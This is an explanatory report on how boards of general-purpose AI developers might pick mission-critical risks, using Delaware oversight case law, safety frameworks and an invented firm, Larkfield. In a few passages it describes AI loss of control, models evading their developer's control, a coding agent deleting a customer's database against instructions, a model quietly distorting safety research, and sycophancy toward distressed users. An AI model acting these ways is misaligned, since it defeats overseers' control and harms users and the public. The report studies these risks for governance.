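# How general-purpose AI developers decide which risks are mission-critical

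## What a mission-critical risk is, and why many uses make it hard to name

A mission-critical risk is a risk so central to a company's business that its board of directors must have its own system for monitoring it. The phrase comes from the corporate law of Delaware, the US state where many large American companies register. For a company with one product, the risk can be obvious. A listeria outbreak in 2015 forced the ice-cream maker Blue Bell Creameries to recall everything it sold, and a shareholder sued the directors. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because food safety was, as the law firm Goodwin put it in *The Caremark Chimera* (2019), an "essential and mission critical" area for such a company.

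A developer of general-purpose AI has no equally obvious candidate for its mission-critical risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks rather than one specialised function. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a developer has a strong incentive to train one model and sell it for many uses, such as a chatbot, an agent that writes and runs code, a component in other firms' software, or a tool for government offices. Its users at any one time may include a teenager in distress, a bank's engineers, a fraudster and a ministry.

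For this developer, AI safety is a poor parallel to food safety at Blue Bell, because a general-purpose model's dangerous abilities are mostly its useful ones. An ice cream factory can get rid of listeria and still sell its ice cream. Customers pay for a model that finds flaws in software, but an attacker who runs the same model can use those flaws to break in. In one competition that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

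One department can also handle food safety, with swabs, temperature logs and a trained inspector, whereas AI safety covers jobs that have little in common except the model. The same report sorts its emerging risks into eight categories, from biological weapons to the labour market. The specialists who test whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen are not the people who would notice that it is putting junior writers out of work.

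### Frameworks, and the main kinds of harm

Since September 2023, some developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which state the severe risks they test for and what they do when a model becomes dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Most of the twelve work similarly. The developer picks a few areas of risk, which OpenAI calls tracked categories. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are on most lists. For each category, the developer writes a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to a specific harm. From this it derives a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it must have stronger safeguards, and then tests whether the model reaches it. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry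 when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently minimised the risk.

A tracked category is not automatically a mission-critical risk, because engineers can test for something for years without any director hearing about it. Still, the frameworks supply much of the vocabulary that a board will encounter, beginning with misuse, which is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

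Loss of control is harder to define because definitions differ in how severe the loss must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents that definition alongside a broader one from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which requires only that people have lost the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

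For a board, it is even more useful to define the term more broadly, as harm from a model acting against its developer's or user's intent in ways that people fail to stop or correct. This covers both a coding agent that wipes a customer's database against instructions and the extreme case, so directors can watch for the small failures that might come first. The extreme case has also moved closer. The international report judged that the systems of its day lacked the capabilities for it, but its evidence stops before December 2025. By October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was telling investors that misaligned behaviour inside the company could result in "models operating outside of our intended controls" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

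Reputational harm is a loss of trust among customers, investors, staff or governments. It usually follows some other failure, which need not be technical. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic warned in its disclosures of more "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" if its models develop too fast for adequate safety measures. Nolan reports that Anthropic also warned that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude could cause "significant reputational harm" whoever wins in court.

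### Critical to what?

A risk may be "mission-critical" because it threatens the company's survival, its stated public purpose, or people outside the company, who may never have bought anything from it. At an ice-cream maker, contamination threatens all three, since it can kill customers, close plants and defeat the company's purpose of feeding people. The company therefore doesn't need to decide which meaning applies.

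They can differ at an AI developer. For example, a developer might rent all its computing power from a single supplier, use its own model to do much of its safety research, and say it exists to make advanced AI safe.

- If the supplier cancels the contract, the company may be bankrupt within months, though hardly anyone outside it comes to harm. Judged by survival, this is the critical risk.
- If the model quietly distorts the safety research, sales can go on rising while the company fails at the one thing it says it is for. Judged by public purpose, the board should be watching this instead.
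- If a customer uses the model to help build a biological weapon, thousands of strangers may die. Judged by harm to outsiders, nothing else on the list comes near it.

The meanings partly overlap, because a large enough catastrophe would destroy the developer too. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover one. The meanings diverge most when a company can afford the serious harm it causes to others.

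Some developers have a legal reason to consider all of this. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that pursues a declared public benefit alongside profit. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code, the directors of such a company must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, describes that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly and "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

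A Delaware court first addressed public benefit corporations in 2026, in a case about a sale of control. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026), the court held that the directors' duty cannot simply be to get stockholders the best value. It also applied the statute's safe harbour for balancing decisions, which gives boards considerable discretion. The statute matches the meanings of "mission-critical" closely but not exactly. It governs how directors weigh interests, not which risks they monitor, and stockholders can lose a lot of money even when the company's survival is not in doubt.

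The case law doesn't settle which meaning should count either. The court in the ice-cream case referred to a compliance issue "intrinsically critical to the company's business operation", as quoted by the law firm Jones Day in *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). That wording leans towards the survival meaning. But Delaware courts have given no clear standard for what is mission-critical, as Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics notes in *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*.

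Developers already publish documents that bear on each meaning of "mission-critical", though they wrote none of them to help a board choose between those meanings. The prospectus is the relevant document for survival. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that Anthropic's prospectus counts catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents only as possible costs to Anthropic. Chakravorti, who keeps a register of 103 AI risks with the charity Oxfam, found that the prospectus omits some of them, including the loss of professional skills among people who rely on AI. Some entries in the register concern other technology, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm, so Anthropic did not need to cover every entry. The general complaint is still fair, because a prospectus is meant to protect investors and has no natural place for harms that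 never affect the company's accounts.

Developers state their public purpose in mission statements, but these are too broad to help them choose which risks are mission-critical. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) opens with the mission statements of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all refer to humanity as a whole. Almost any serious risk threatens a mission that broad. Frontier safety frameworks address harm to people outside the company, but they focus on severe harm and cover ordinary harm much less.

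### What follows from the label

Calling a risk mission-critical has legal consequences. Directors owe the company a duty of oversight, called the Caremark duty after a 1996 case, which requires them to make a good-faith effort to set up a board-level reporting system and respond to its warnings. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) explains that when a risk is mission-critical, the board must set up oversight specifically for it. It adds that a breach counts as disloyalty, so the clauses companies commonly use to shield directors from liability for carelessness don't protect them. Plaintiffs face a high bar because they must show bad faith, not just negligence.

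For the label "mission-critical" to have any effect inside a company, the risk should get time on the board's agenda, staff whose main job is to manage it, and testing on a fixed schedule, including before each release. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) explains that the board's attention matters because only the board oversees senior managers, who could otherwise chase short-term results and ignore risks.

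The last is the power to delay a release, which is where calling a risk mission-critical costs the developer money. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared contain conditions for halting deployment, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found oversight by a board-level risk committee at only three of twelve developers. At OpenAI, one of the three, the board can reverse a decision by the company's leadership.

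A board's formal power may also fail in practice. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Staff revolted, investors applied pressure, and four days later Altman was back and most of the directors responsible were leaving. The dispute was about trust in Altman, not a model release, but a board that wants to hold back a profitable model should expect similar pressure from staff and investors.

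All four are scarce, so a board can't solve its problem by calling every risk critical. If directors spent forty hours a year in meetings, they could give four critical risks ten hours each, but sixty would get only forty minutes each, even if they discussed nothing else. A long list weakens the power to delay even more. If any of sixty risks can stop a release, either nothing ships or the staff learn to ignore warnings, and the second is much more likely at a company with competitors.

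Anthropic's prospectus lists risks without ranking them. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in the prospectus Meta published when it went public, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The section covers both the possible loss of key staff and the possibility of catastrophe. A prospectus is supposed to be exhaustive, so this isn't evidence that Anthropic's directors are confused about priorities, but the list would make a poor agenda for them.

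### An invented company: Larkfield

Larkfield is an invented example, as are its figures. The company has trained one general-purpose model and sells it through four lines of business. If asked to name the critical risk, the head of each line might answer as follows.

| Line of business | Share of revenue | The risk its manager would probably name |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | 40% | The model encourages a distressed user to self-harm |
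| Coding agent | 35% | The agent destroys or leaks a customer's code |
| Access for other firms' software | 20% | A fraudster works through another firm's app, where Larkfield can't see who is asking |
| Government contracts | 5% | An agency wrongs a citizen on the model's advice |

Each of these managers has a point, and revenue is a poor guide to choosing among their answers. A board that went by revenue alone would choose the chatbot, the largest line. But Larkfield has only one model, so it is open to a shared-model failure, in which a fault in the model, or an order against it, affects every product at once. If a regulator orders Larkfield to withdraw the model, all its revenue is at stake, whichever product prompted the order. The smallest line can also hurt the others. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned its quarrel with the Pentagon might lead customers to delay purchases, forgo them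 or demand extra contractual protection. Larkfield could get into a similar quarrel over contracts that bring in 5% of its income.

So Larkfield's directors can't identify its mission-critical risks from an organisation chart. They have to work through several steps, and the order matters. They first list the candidate risks, including any that belong to the model and to no single product. They then drop those that would not threaten the company, its purpose or outsiders even if they happened. They compare the list with the risks that other developers track only after this screening, because a board that starts with a competitor's list will tend to end up with the same one. Next, they rank the remaining risks and assign each of the few at the top to a board committee and to named staff. They revise the choice when the model gains a new ability or the company finds a new kind of customer.

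## How courts identify the critical risk when a company has several products

Delaware judges have ruled on a few companies with several products, including an aircraft maker, a drug distributor and Walmart. In each case, they were deciding whether stockholders could sue directors for neglect. That is a narrower question than what a board ought to watch, so the rulings are only a limited guide for boards like Larkfield's.

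### What the duty of oversight requires

The Caremark duty is named after Caremark International, a health-care company whose stockholders sued its directors after it allegedly broke federal law by paying doctors for referrals. In 1996 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the trial court for the state's corporate disputes, explained in that case that directors must make sure appropriate information reaches them. King (2021), in *Marchand v. Barnhill's Impact on the Duty of Oversight*, notes that the court did not expect directors to run a "system of espionage".

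The Delaware Supreme Court endorsed the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and set out two ways directors can breach it. They can utterly fail to set up any system for reporting problems to the board, or they can have such a system but consciously ignore the problems reported through it, which lawyers call ignoring red flags.

In both situations the plaintiff must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. Under *Stone*, such a failure is a form of disloyalty, so the usual liability shields don't cover it. The judge in *Caremark* had already called failure of oversight "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Judges have quoted the line many times since, as Vice Chancellor Zurn noted in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021).

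Directors rarely write down that they are neglecting something, so judges usually have to infer it. As King explains the reasoning in *Marchand*, Blue Bell made only ice cream, so its directors must have known that they had to oversee food safety. If they had no system for doing so, a judge could infer that they hadn't tried in good faith. In this legal sense, a mission-critical risk is one so obvious that directors can't believably say they overlooked it. It need not be the risk that would do the most harm.

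The duty is also modest. A board must try to put a reasonable system in place, and directors have wide discretion over its design. A company can therefore suffer a disaster even though its board did not breach the duty.

Most of the rulings come very early in a case, when the judge takes well-supported allegations as true. The claim belongs to the company, because the company lost the money, so a stockholder can normally pursue it only by showing that the board can't be trusted to decide whether to sue. To do that, the stockholder must allege detailed facts suggesting that at least half of the directors might be liable or have some other conflict. Stockholders who get past this stage win the right to gather evidence. The plaintiff in *Marchand* won only that right, as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2019) points out, and nobody had yet proved that Blue Bell's directors did anything wrong.

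### One product, one regulator and danger to life

Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people. The company shut down all its plants and laid off over a third of its workforce, as the Delaware Supreme Court recounts. Its directors had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. They didn't learn of the problem until after the first limited recall, two years after the first evidence of listeria. Paul Kruse, the chairman and chief executive, had received the regulator's findings, but the minutes contain no sign that he shared them with the other directors.

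The trial court had dismissed the suit, citing Blue Bell's sanitation manual. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that routine requirements of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates food and medicines in the US, are not usually directed at boards. Blue Bell's compliance with some of them therefore didn't show that its directors were overseeing anything. Food safety was critical because of the nature of the business. Foley & Lardner's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards* summarises the court's view that a company selling only ice cream could thrive only if customers were confident that its ice cream was safe to eat.

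Later in 2019 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Clovis Oncology, which had several drugs in development but only one that showed real promise, a lung cancer treatment called Roci. The rules of Roci's clinical trial counted a tumour as having responded only if a second scan confirmed that it had shrunk, but Clovis was also reporting unconfirmed responses.

Unlike Blue Bell, Clovis had two board committees with compliance duties. The stockholders alleged that the directors knew the rules, saw that the company was breaking them and did nothing. The judge, as quoted by King, described them as having their "hands on their ears to muffle the alarms". The ruling also widened the idea of a single product to cover a company that depends on one product, as Clovis depended on Roci, even if it makes others.

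Boeing fits this pattern less easily. Commercial aircraft was the largest of its four divisions, with 61.7% of revenue in 2017. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after software relying on a single faulty sensor pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people. According to the stockholders, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general, but it never used the word "safety" in connection with the 737 MAX from the plane's development until its grounding. After the first crash, the committee discussed the plane only during parts of five-minute slots, and those discussions covered supply chains, factory disruption and legal issues.

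An email from one of Boeing's directors gave Vice Chancellor Zurn direct evidence of what the directors knew. Days after the second crash, that director proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He later recalled that at the medical device company Medtronic, where he and another Boeing director had both served, every board meeting began with product safety, before finances.

These three cases share a dominant product, a powerful regulator and a danger to life. King, who was writing shortly before the Boeing ruling, examines how far the first of these factors can stretch and finds two possible interpretations:

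- A court could treat each division as a single-product company if it sells one kind of thing. King thinks this unlikely, because so many companies organise themselves by product line that stockholders could sue almost any of them.
- A court could ask whether the company as a whole depends on one product. On the stockholders' figures Boeing qualified, since commercial aircraft produced about 80% of its annual net earnings, and the 737 MAX made up 4,000 of the 5,900 aircraft on order.

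King correctly predicted that the suit would survive, but the Delaware Court of Chancery reached that result without asking whether Boeing counts as a single-product company. Vice Chancellor Zurn called aircraft safety "essential and mission critical", noted that outside regulators govern it, and referred to products that are "widely distributed and used by consumers". A dominant product therefore looks like good evidence that a risk is critical, but not a requirement.

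King also argues, more importantly for an AI developer, that the inference about what directors knew becomes weaker as the number of critical risks grows. A judge can easily conclude that a board consciously neglected a risk if it was the only obvious one to watch, but a director with eight to watch can say, perhaps truthfully, that the other seven took up the time. Larkfield has several critical risks. The developer that could cause harm in the most ways may therefore be the hardest to hold responsible for neglecting any one of them.

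### When the risk lies in one part of the business

Delaware judges have found critical risks in companies with several lines of business. Plains All American Pipeline moves oil through thousands of miles of pipeline and also runs storage facilities and a supply business. In 2020 the Court of Chancery treated its pipelines' integrity as mission-critical. The judge relied on *Marchand*, even though Plains was a partnership and its directors' duty came from a contract.

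The drug distributor AmerisourceBergen is a more useful example because the trouble came from one subsidiary, a cancer drug business it had acquired in 2001. Quimbee's *Teamsters Local 443 Health Services & Insurance Plan v. Chou* describes how the subsidiary took the excess from single-dose syringes and used it to fill extra syringes, which were not sterile. The resulting criminal and civil penalties came to $885 million, according to Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a March 2026 post on how boards should oversee AI that improves itself.

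AmerisourceBergen was a much more complicated business than Blue Bell, but in 2020 the court let the stockholders' suit go ahead. It held that ignoring laws on the safety of cancer drugs was "directly inimical to the central purpose" of the company's business, and the Delaware Court of Chancery quotes this passage in the Boeing ruling. Only one subsidiary had broken these laws, but that did not protect the board from the suit, because supplying safe medicines was the central purpose of the whole company.

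The case also shows that an early victory may not last. The company appointed a special committee, which ultimately consisted of one independent director, to investigate. The committee concluded that most of the board had committed no breach and recommended dropping the suit. The court dismissed it in November 2023, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023).

Walmart is further still from a single-product company. It ran over 5,000 pharmacies that dispensed prescription opioids, and until April 2018 it was also their wholesale supplier, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Opinion Addressing Defendants' Motion to Dismiss on the Basis of Laches*. Stockholders accused its directors and officers of failing to oversee all this. Morris James' *Plaintiff Overcomes Rule 23.1 in Walmart Opioids Litigation* (2023) separates their claims into three kinds:

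- Directors and officers knew that Walmart was breaking its legal obligations and chose profit over compliance.
- They ignored a series of red flags.
- They failed to set up an adequate information system.

In April 2023 the court refused to dismiss most of the case. According to Potter Anderson's *Ontario Provincial Council of Carpenters' Pension Trust Fund v. S. Robson Walton*, the court found that half the directors either might have acted in bad faith or had family ties to a possible defendant. The court approved a $123 million settlement in December 2024. Berman Tabacco (2025), one of the firms that brought the suit, adds that Walmart agreed to maintain certain governance practices for at least five years.

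A claim about knowing law-breaking or ignored red flags doesn't depend on pharmacies being central to Walmart. Once directors know that a department is breaking the law, its share of sales makes little difference to whether they should act. How central the risk is to the business matters much more when no warning has reached the board, because it helps a judge decide whether the directors should have looked for one.

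Larkfield's government contracts bring in only 5% of revenue, so a judge might forgive the board for having no special system to monitor them. But if an agency's lawyers write to the board that Larkfield's model is unlawfully denying people benefits, the board can no longer use the contracts' small share of revenue to excuse inaction.

### Does a shared component make a company more exposed?

Unlike Walmart, a general-purpose AI developer runs all its products on a single model. The Stanford Law School post bases a legal argument on this kind of structure. It concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system changes its own code or training, with little human review, so that later versions become better at improving themselves. The post argues that a company with ten product lines built on such a system is more exposed than a single-product company "because the failure propagates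 across every line simultaneously". Having many products would then be no defence, and a court would ask whether the risk is central to the company's operations.

This argument doesn't depend on self-improvement, so it should apply equally to an ordinary model that several products share. It also fits the case law reasonably well, since Larkfield depends on one model as Clovis depended on one drug. The AmerisourceBergen ruling suggests that judges will focus on what a company's businesses have in common rather than on its internal divisions.

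Calling the shared model Larkfield's critical risk is too vague, because it identifies a component rather than a specific hazard. At Blue Bell, the hazard was listeria in the ice cream, and food safety rules set out how to look for it. A plaintiff suing Larkfield's board would still have to say what the directors should have been watching for in the model.

Failures also don't all spread in the way the argument assumes. If an attacker secretly altered Larkfield's model so that it leaked data, every product would be affected. If the model tends to agree with distressed users, the chatbot could do terrible harm while the coding agent's customers notice nothing. Only the leak is clearly a shared-model failure, even though both problems come from the same model.

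A fault that affects ten products may cost a company more than a fault that affects one, but directors' liability depends on what they knowingly neglected, not on the size of the loss. A shared model therefore helps a plaintiff only if it makes the danger more obvious to the board. At Larkfield it probably does, since any director knows that all four product lines use the same model.

Larkfield's position depends heavily on which approach a court takes.

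| Approach | What would be critical at Larkfield |
|---|---|
| Treat each line of business as its own company, which King considers unlikely | Four risks, one for each manager |
| Look for one product on which the company depends, as in Clovis | Perhaps the chatbot's main risk, though the chatbot brings in only 40% of revenue |
| Look for a legal obligation central to the whole business, as at AmerisourceBergen | Unclear, because no one regulator covers all four lines |
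| Look for a component that every product shares, as the Stanford post proposes | Failures of the model that affect several products |

Only the last of these approaches directs Larkfield's board to something its product managers would miss, but it is also the least tested. The Stanford Law School post acknowledges that no court had yet applied the mission-critical label to a company that depends on self-improving AI, and that nobody had brought a case. It adds that *Marchand* involved an immediate physical danger and established regulation, and that Delaware courts have not automatically extended its reasoning to software.

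### Business risk and broken law

The SolarWinds case of 2022 shows why software companies may be different. Attackers had compromised SolarWinds' update mechanism and used it to enter the networks of thousands of customers, including several US federal agencies. Stockholders accused the board of failing to oversee cybersecurity. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit because the stockholders had not alleged specific facts showing bad faith, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed.

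The Stanford Law School post relates the case to a broader distinction between breaking the law and taking a business risk. Delaware courts have not held directors liable for failing to monitor a pure business risk unless the directors ignored red flags in bad faith or the company violated the law. Blue Bell, Clovis, Boeing and AmerisourceBergen all had detailed safety rules to follow. Leaving a company open to criminals may be unwise, but that alone does not amount to bad faith.

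The SolarWinds case is awkward for AI developers because it resembles misuse. Outsiders used the company's product to attack other people, as they might use a model to help them write malware. Most developers track the risks of biological weapons and cyberattacks, but the duty of oversight gives a board little legal reason to monitor either unless a statute requires it or there has been a specific warning. At Larkfield, fraud committed through another firm's app would probably count as a business risk. So would a coding agent deleting a customer's files, which is mainly a contract issue.

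Legislation can turn some of these risks into matters of legal compliance, as California's SB 53 does by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks. A breach of that law still would not prove bad faith, and the law does not cover smaller developers. The earlier cases were also simple because each company had one main regulator with authority over its product, which an AI developer lacks. Boeing, for example, could not sell a 737 MAX until the Federal Aviation Administration had certified it.

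The post advises company lawyers to present AI safety to the board as a compliance and safety obligation, not as a question of business efficiency. This is sensible advice, but presenting it that way can't create a legal duty where none exists. The post also observes that a board that was told of its obligations under SB 53 and ignored them has a bad-faith problem, while a board that was never told has only a governance problem. Directors might conclude that they are safer not knowing. The duty to set up a reporting system exists to stop directors from avoiding liability this way, although it works best when the risk is obvious.

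Company officers have less room than directors to plead ignorance. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery recognised that officers owe a duty of oversight within their areas of responsibility and must report red flags to the board. At Larkfield, this duty would cover the chief technology officer and whoever approves the training of new models. A head of safety who learns that a test has failed must tell the board without waiting to be asked.

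### What a public benefit purpose adds

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated purpose alongside profit. This could help a plaintiff show what the directors knew, which is the hardest part of an oversight suit. In the AmerisourceBergen case, the judge had to infer the company's central purpose from its business. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation states its purpose, which includes developing advanced AI responsibly. A director who had never asked for a report on safety would struggle to explain why safety hadn't seemed important.

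A company's stated purpose helps much less in choosing among risks. A purpose such as responsible development could cover pathogens, disobedient agents and lost jobs. It may show that the board had to oversee safety in some form, but not that the board should have put biological weapons ahead of fraud.

The statute's safe harbour for balancing decisions would probably protect directors who studied the evidence about a risky model and decided to release it. It seems less likely to protect directors who never received any, since they would have had nothing to balance. This remains untested, because the 2026 ruling on public benefit corporations did not concern oversight.

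A more basic difficulty is that an oversight suit seeks to recover the company's own losses. In the Boeing case, Vice Chancellor Zurn called the dead and their families the primary victims, and acknowledged that it might seem callous to turn to the company and its stockholders. The stockholders could sue because the crashes had cost Boeing billions of dollars. JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million* reports that the suit settled for that amount.

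Suppose instead that Larkfield were a public benefit corporation meant to make AI safe, and that its model was distorting its safety research while sales rose. The company would have lost no money for the directors to repay, so its stockholders would have little reason to sue. The people outside the company whom the research was supposed to protect could not sue in the stockholders' place.

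## Drawing up the list of candidate risks

Larkfield's board first has to decide what counts as one item on its list. The four managers each named a risk from their own line of business, but the company could also list its model's capabilities, the possible causes of harm, or the possible harms themselves.

A list organised by product makes it easy to say who is responsible for each entry. However, it leaves out risks that aren't tied to any product, such as theft of the model from Larkfield's servers, and repeats risks that several products share. A fraudster who loses access to the chatbot can carry on through another firm's app, so fraud would appear at least twice.

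A list of capabilities is useful to engineers because they can test a model for each one before release. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists fourteen, including hacking and the control of physical systems. But a capability, such as finding flaws in software, does not necessarily cause harm, and some harms have little to do with capability. For example, a mediocre chatbot can still harm a distressed user by agreeing with whatever they say. The code therefore separately lists propensities, which are tendencies in a model's behaviour, such as discriminatory bias.

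Listing risks by cause separates misuse by malicious users, harmful actions the model takes by itself, and accidents. This is useful because the remedies differ. Larkfield can close a malicious user's account, but it might have to retrain a model that ignores instructions. The cause isn't always clear, though. If a customer's database disappears, an angry employee may have told the coding agent to delete it, the agent may have ignored an instruction, or the instruction may have been ambiguous.

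Directors will probably find consequences easiest to compare. The code groups them into risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These categories are too broad to act on. "Deaths", for example, would cover both a poisoned reservoir and a suicide, and no single safeguard could prevent both.

A list that mixes causes with consequences can count the same loss twice. Suppose criminals use Larkfield's model to break into a hospital's computers, and Larkfield pays $30 million in claims and loses $70 million in contracts as customers leave. If "misuse" and "reputational harm" are separate entries, whoever estimates the cost of misuse will put down $100 million, and whoever estimates reputational harm will put down $70 million for the same lost contracts. The two estimates add up to $170 million for an event that cost $100 million, and the event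 takes up two places on a crowded agenda.

Researchers' lists of risks can also contain overlapping categories. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rate 24 risks, including "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons & cyberattacks". They acknowledge that an AI helping to make a biological weapon "plausibly belongs in both". Both categories ranked among the five most severe risks, so the same danger may account for part of each ranking.

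Larkfield can avoid most of this by listing events. Each entry should describe who or what causes the event, how it happens and who gets hurt. The company can then check an entry by asking what its staff would try to prevent. Reputational harm fails this check because staff would have no separate event to prevent. If trust could fall without any misuse, as in a quarrel with a government customer, the company should list the quarrel.

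### The legal minimum

The EU code is voluntary, and developers sign it as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk". The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that this would mean about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text. Every signatory must assess four risks:

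- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** enabling attacks or accidents, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".
- **Loss of control:** in the code's broad sense, which includes cases where people could still regain control.
- **Cyber offence:** "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including on critical infrastructure.
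- **Harmful manipulation:** the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They first list possible risks based on the five types above, using what they know about the model, similar models, past incidents and near misses. The code's examples include risks to public mental health, discrimination and the concentration of power. Signatories then examine each risk's nature and sources, including how quickly it could develop, whether anyone could reverse it, and which capabilities or propensities might produce it. Finally, they decide which risks are systemic and write scenarios of how each of these could happen.

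The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through products built on the model, but the Act sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss. The capability requirement could exclude some serious harms. For example, a chatbot much less capable than the most advanced models could still deepen a user's despair. A developer might argue that this risk isn't systemic, even though the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists public mental health among its examples.

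California's SB 53 does use numbers. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to mass casualties or very large property losses in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
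- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The definition excludes information that is publicly available in similar form elsewhere, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

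Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 define the term in almost the same way. Both laws, like California's, apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table quotes the thresholds from the California text, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

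| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | "more than 50 people" | "more than fifty people" | "more than 50 people" |
| Damage to or loss of property | "more than one billion dollars ($1,000,000,000)" | "more than one billion dollars" | "more than $1,000,000,000" |
| Time allowed for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
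| What the safety framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

The figure of 50 was a political choice. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York's original law required 100 or more deaths or serious injuries.

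The state definition is narrow. Because the harm must come from a single incident, a chatbot that contributed to sixty deaths in separate incidents over a year would not qualify. The clause on cyberattacks covers only those without meaningful human oversight, so it seems to exclude attacks in which a hacker directs the model step by step. The definition also doesn't mention political manipulation.

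The state laws also cover a risk that isn't one of the EU's four. They count unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

### Longer lists, and what experts put first

A company that listed only the risks the law requires would miss many others. The MIT AI Risk Repository, the basis for the study by Saeri and colleagues, collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts most of them into 24 categories. The categories fall into seven groups, including misinformation, privacy and security, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. A list this long is most useful for finding gaps in a company's own list. Larkfield's staff could go through the 24 categories in an afternoon and ask whether their model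 could cause each type of harm.

Saeri and colleagues used the same categories to find out which risks experts consider most serious. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts they recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

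The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments took no new precautions. The five risks with the highest average severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. Their scores ranged from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, so a board has little reason to rely on their order. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers, is a condition rather than an event. It makes other harms more likely because developers in a hurry may release unsafe models.

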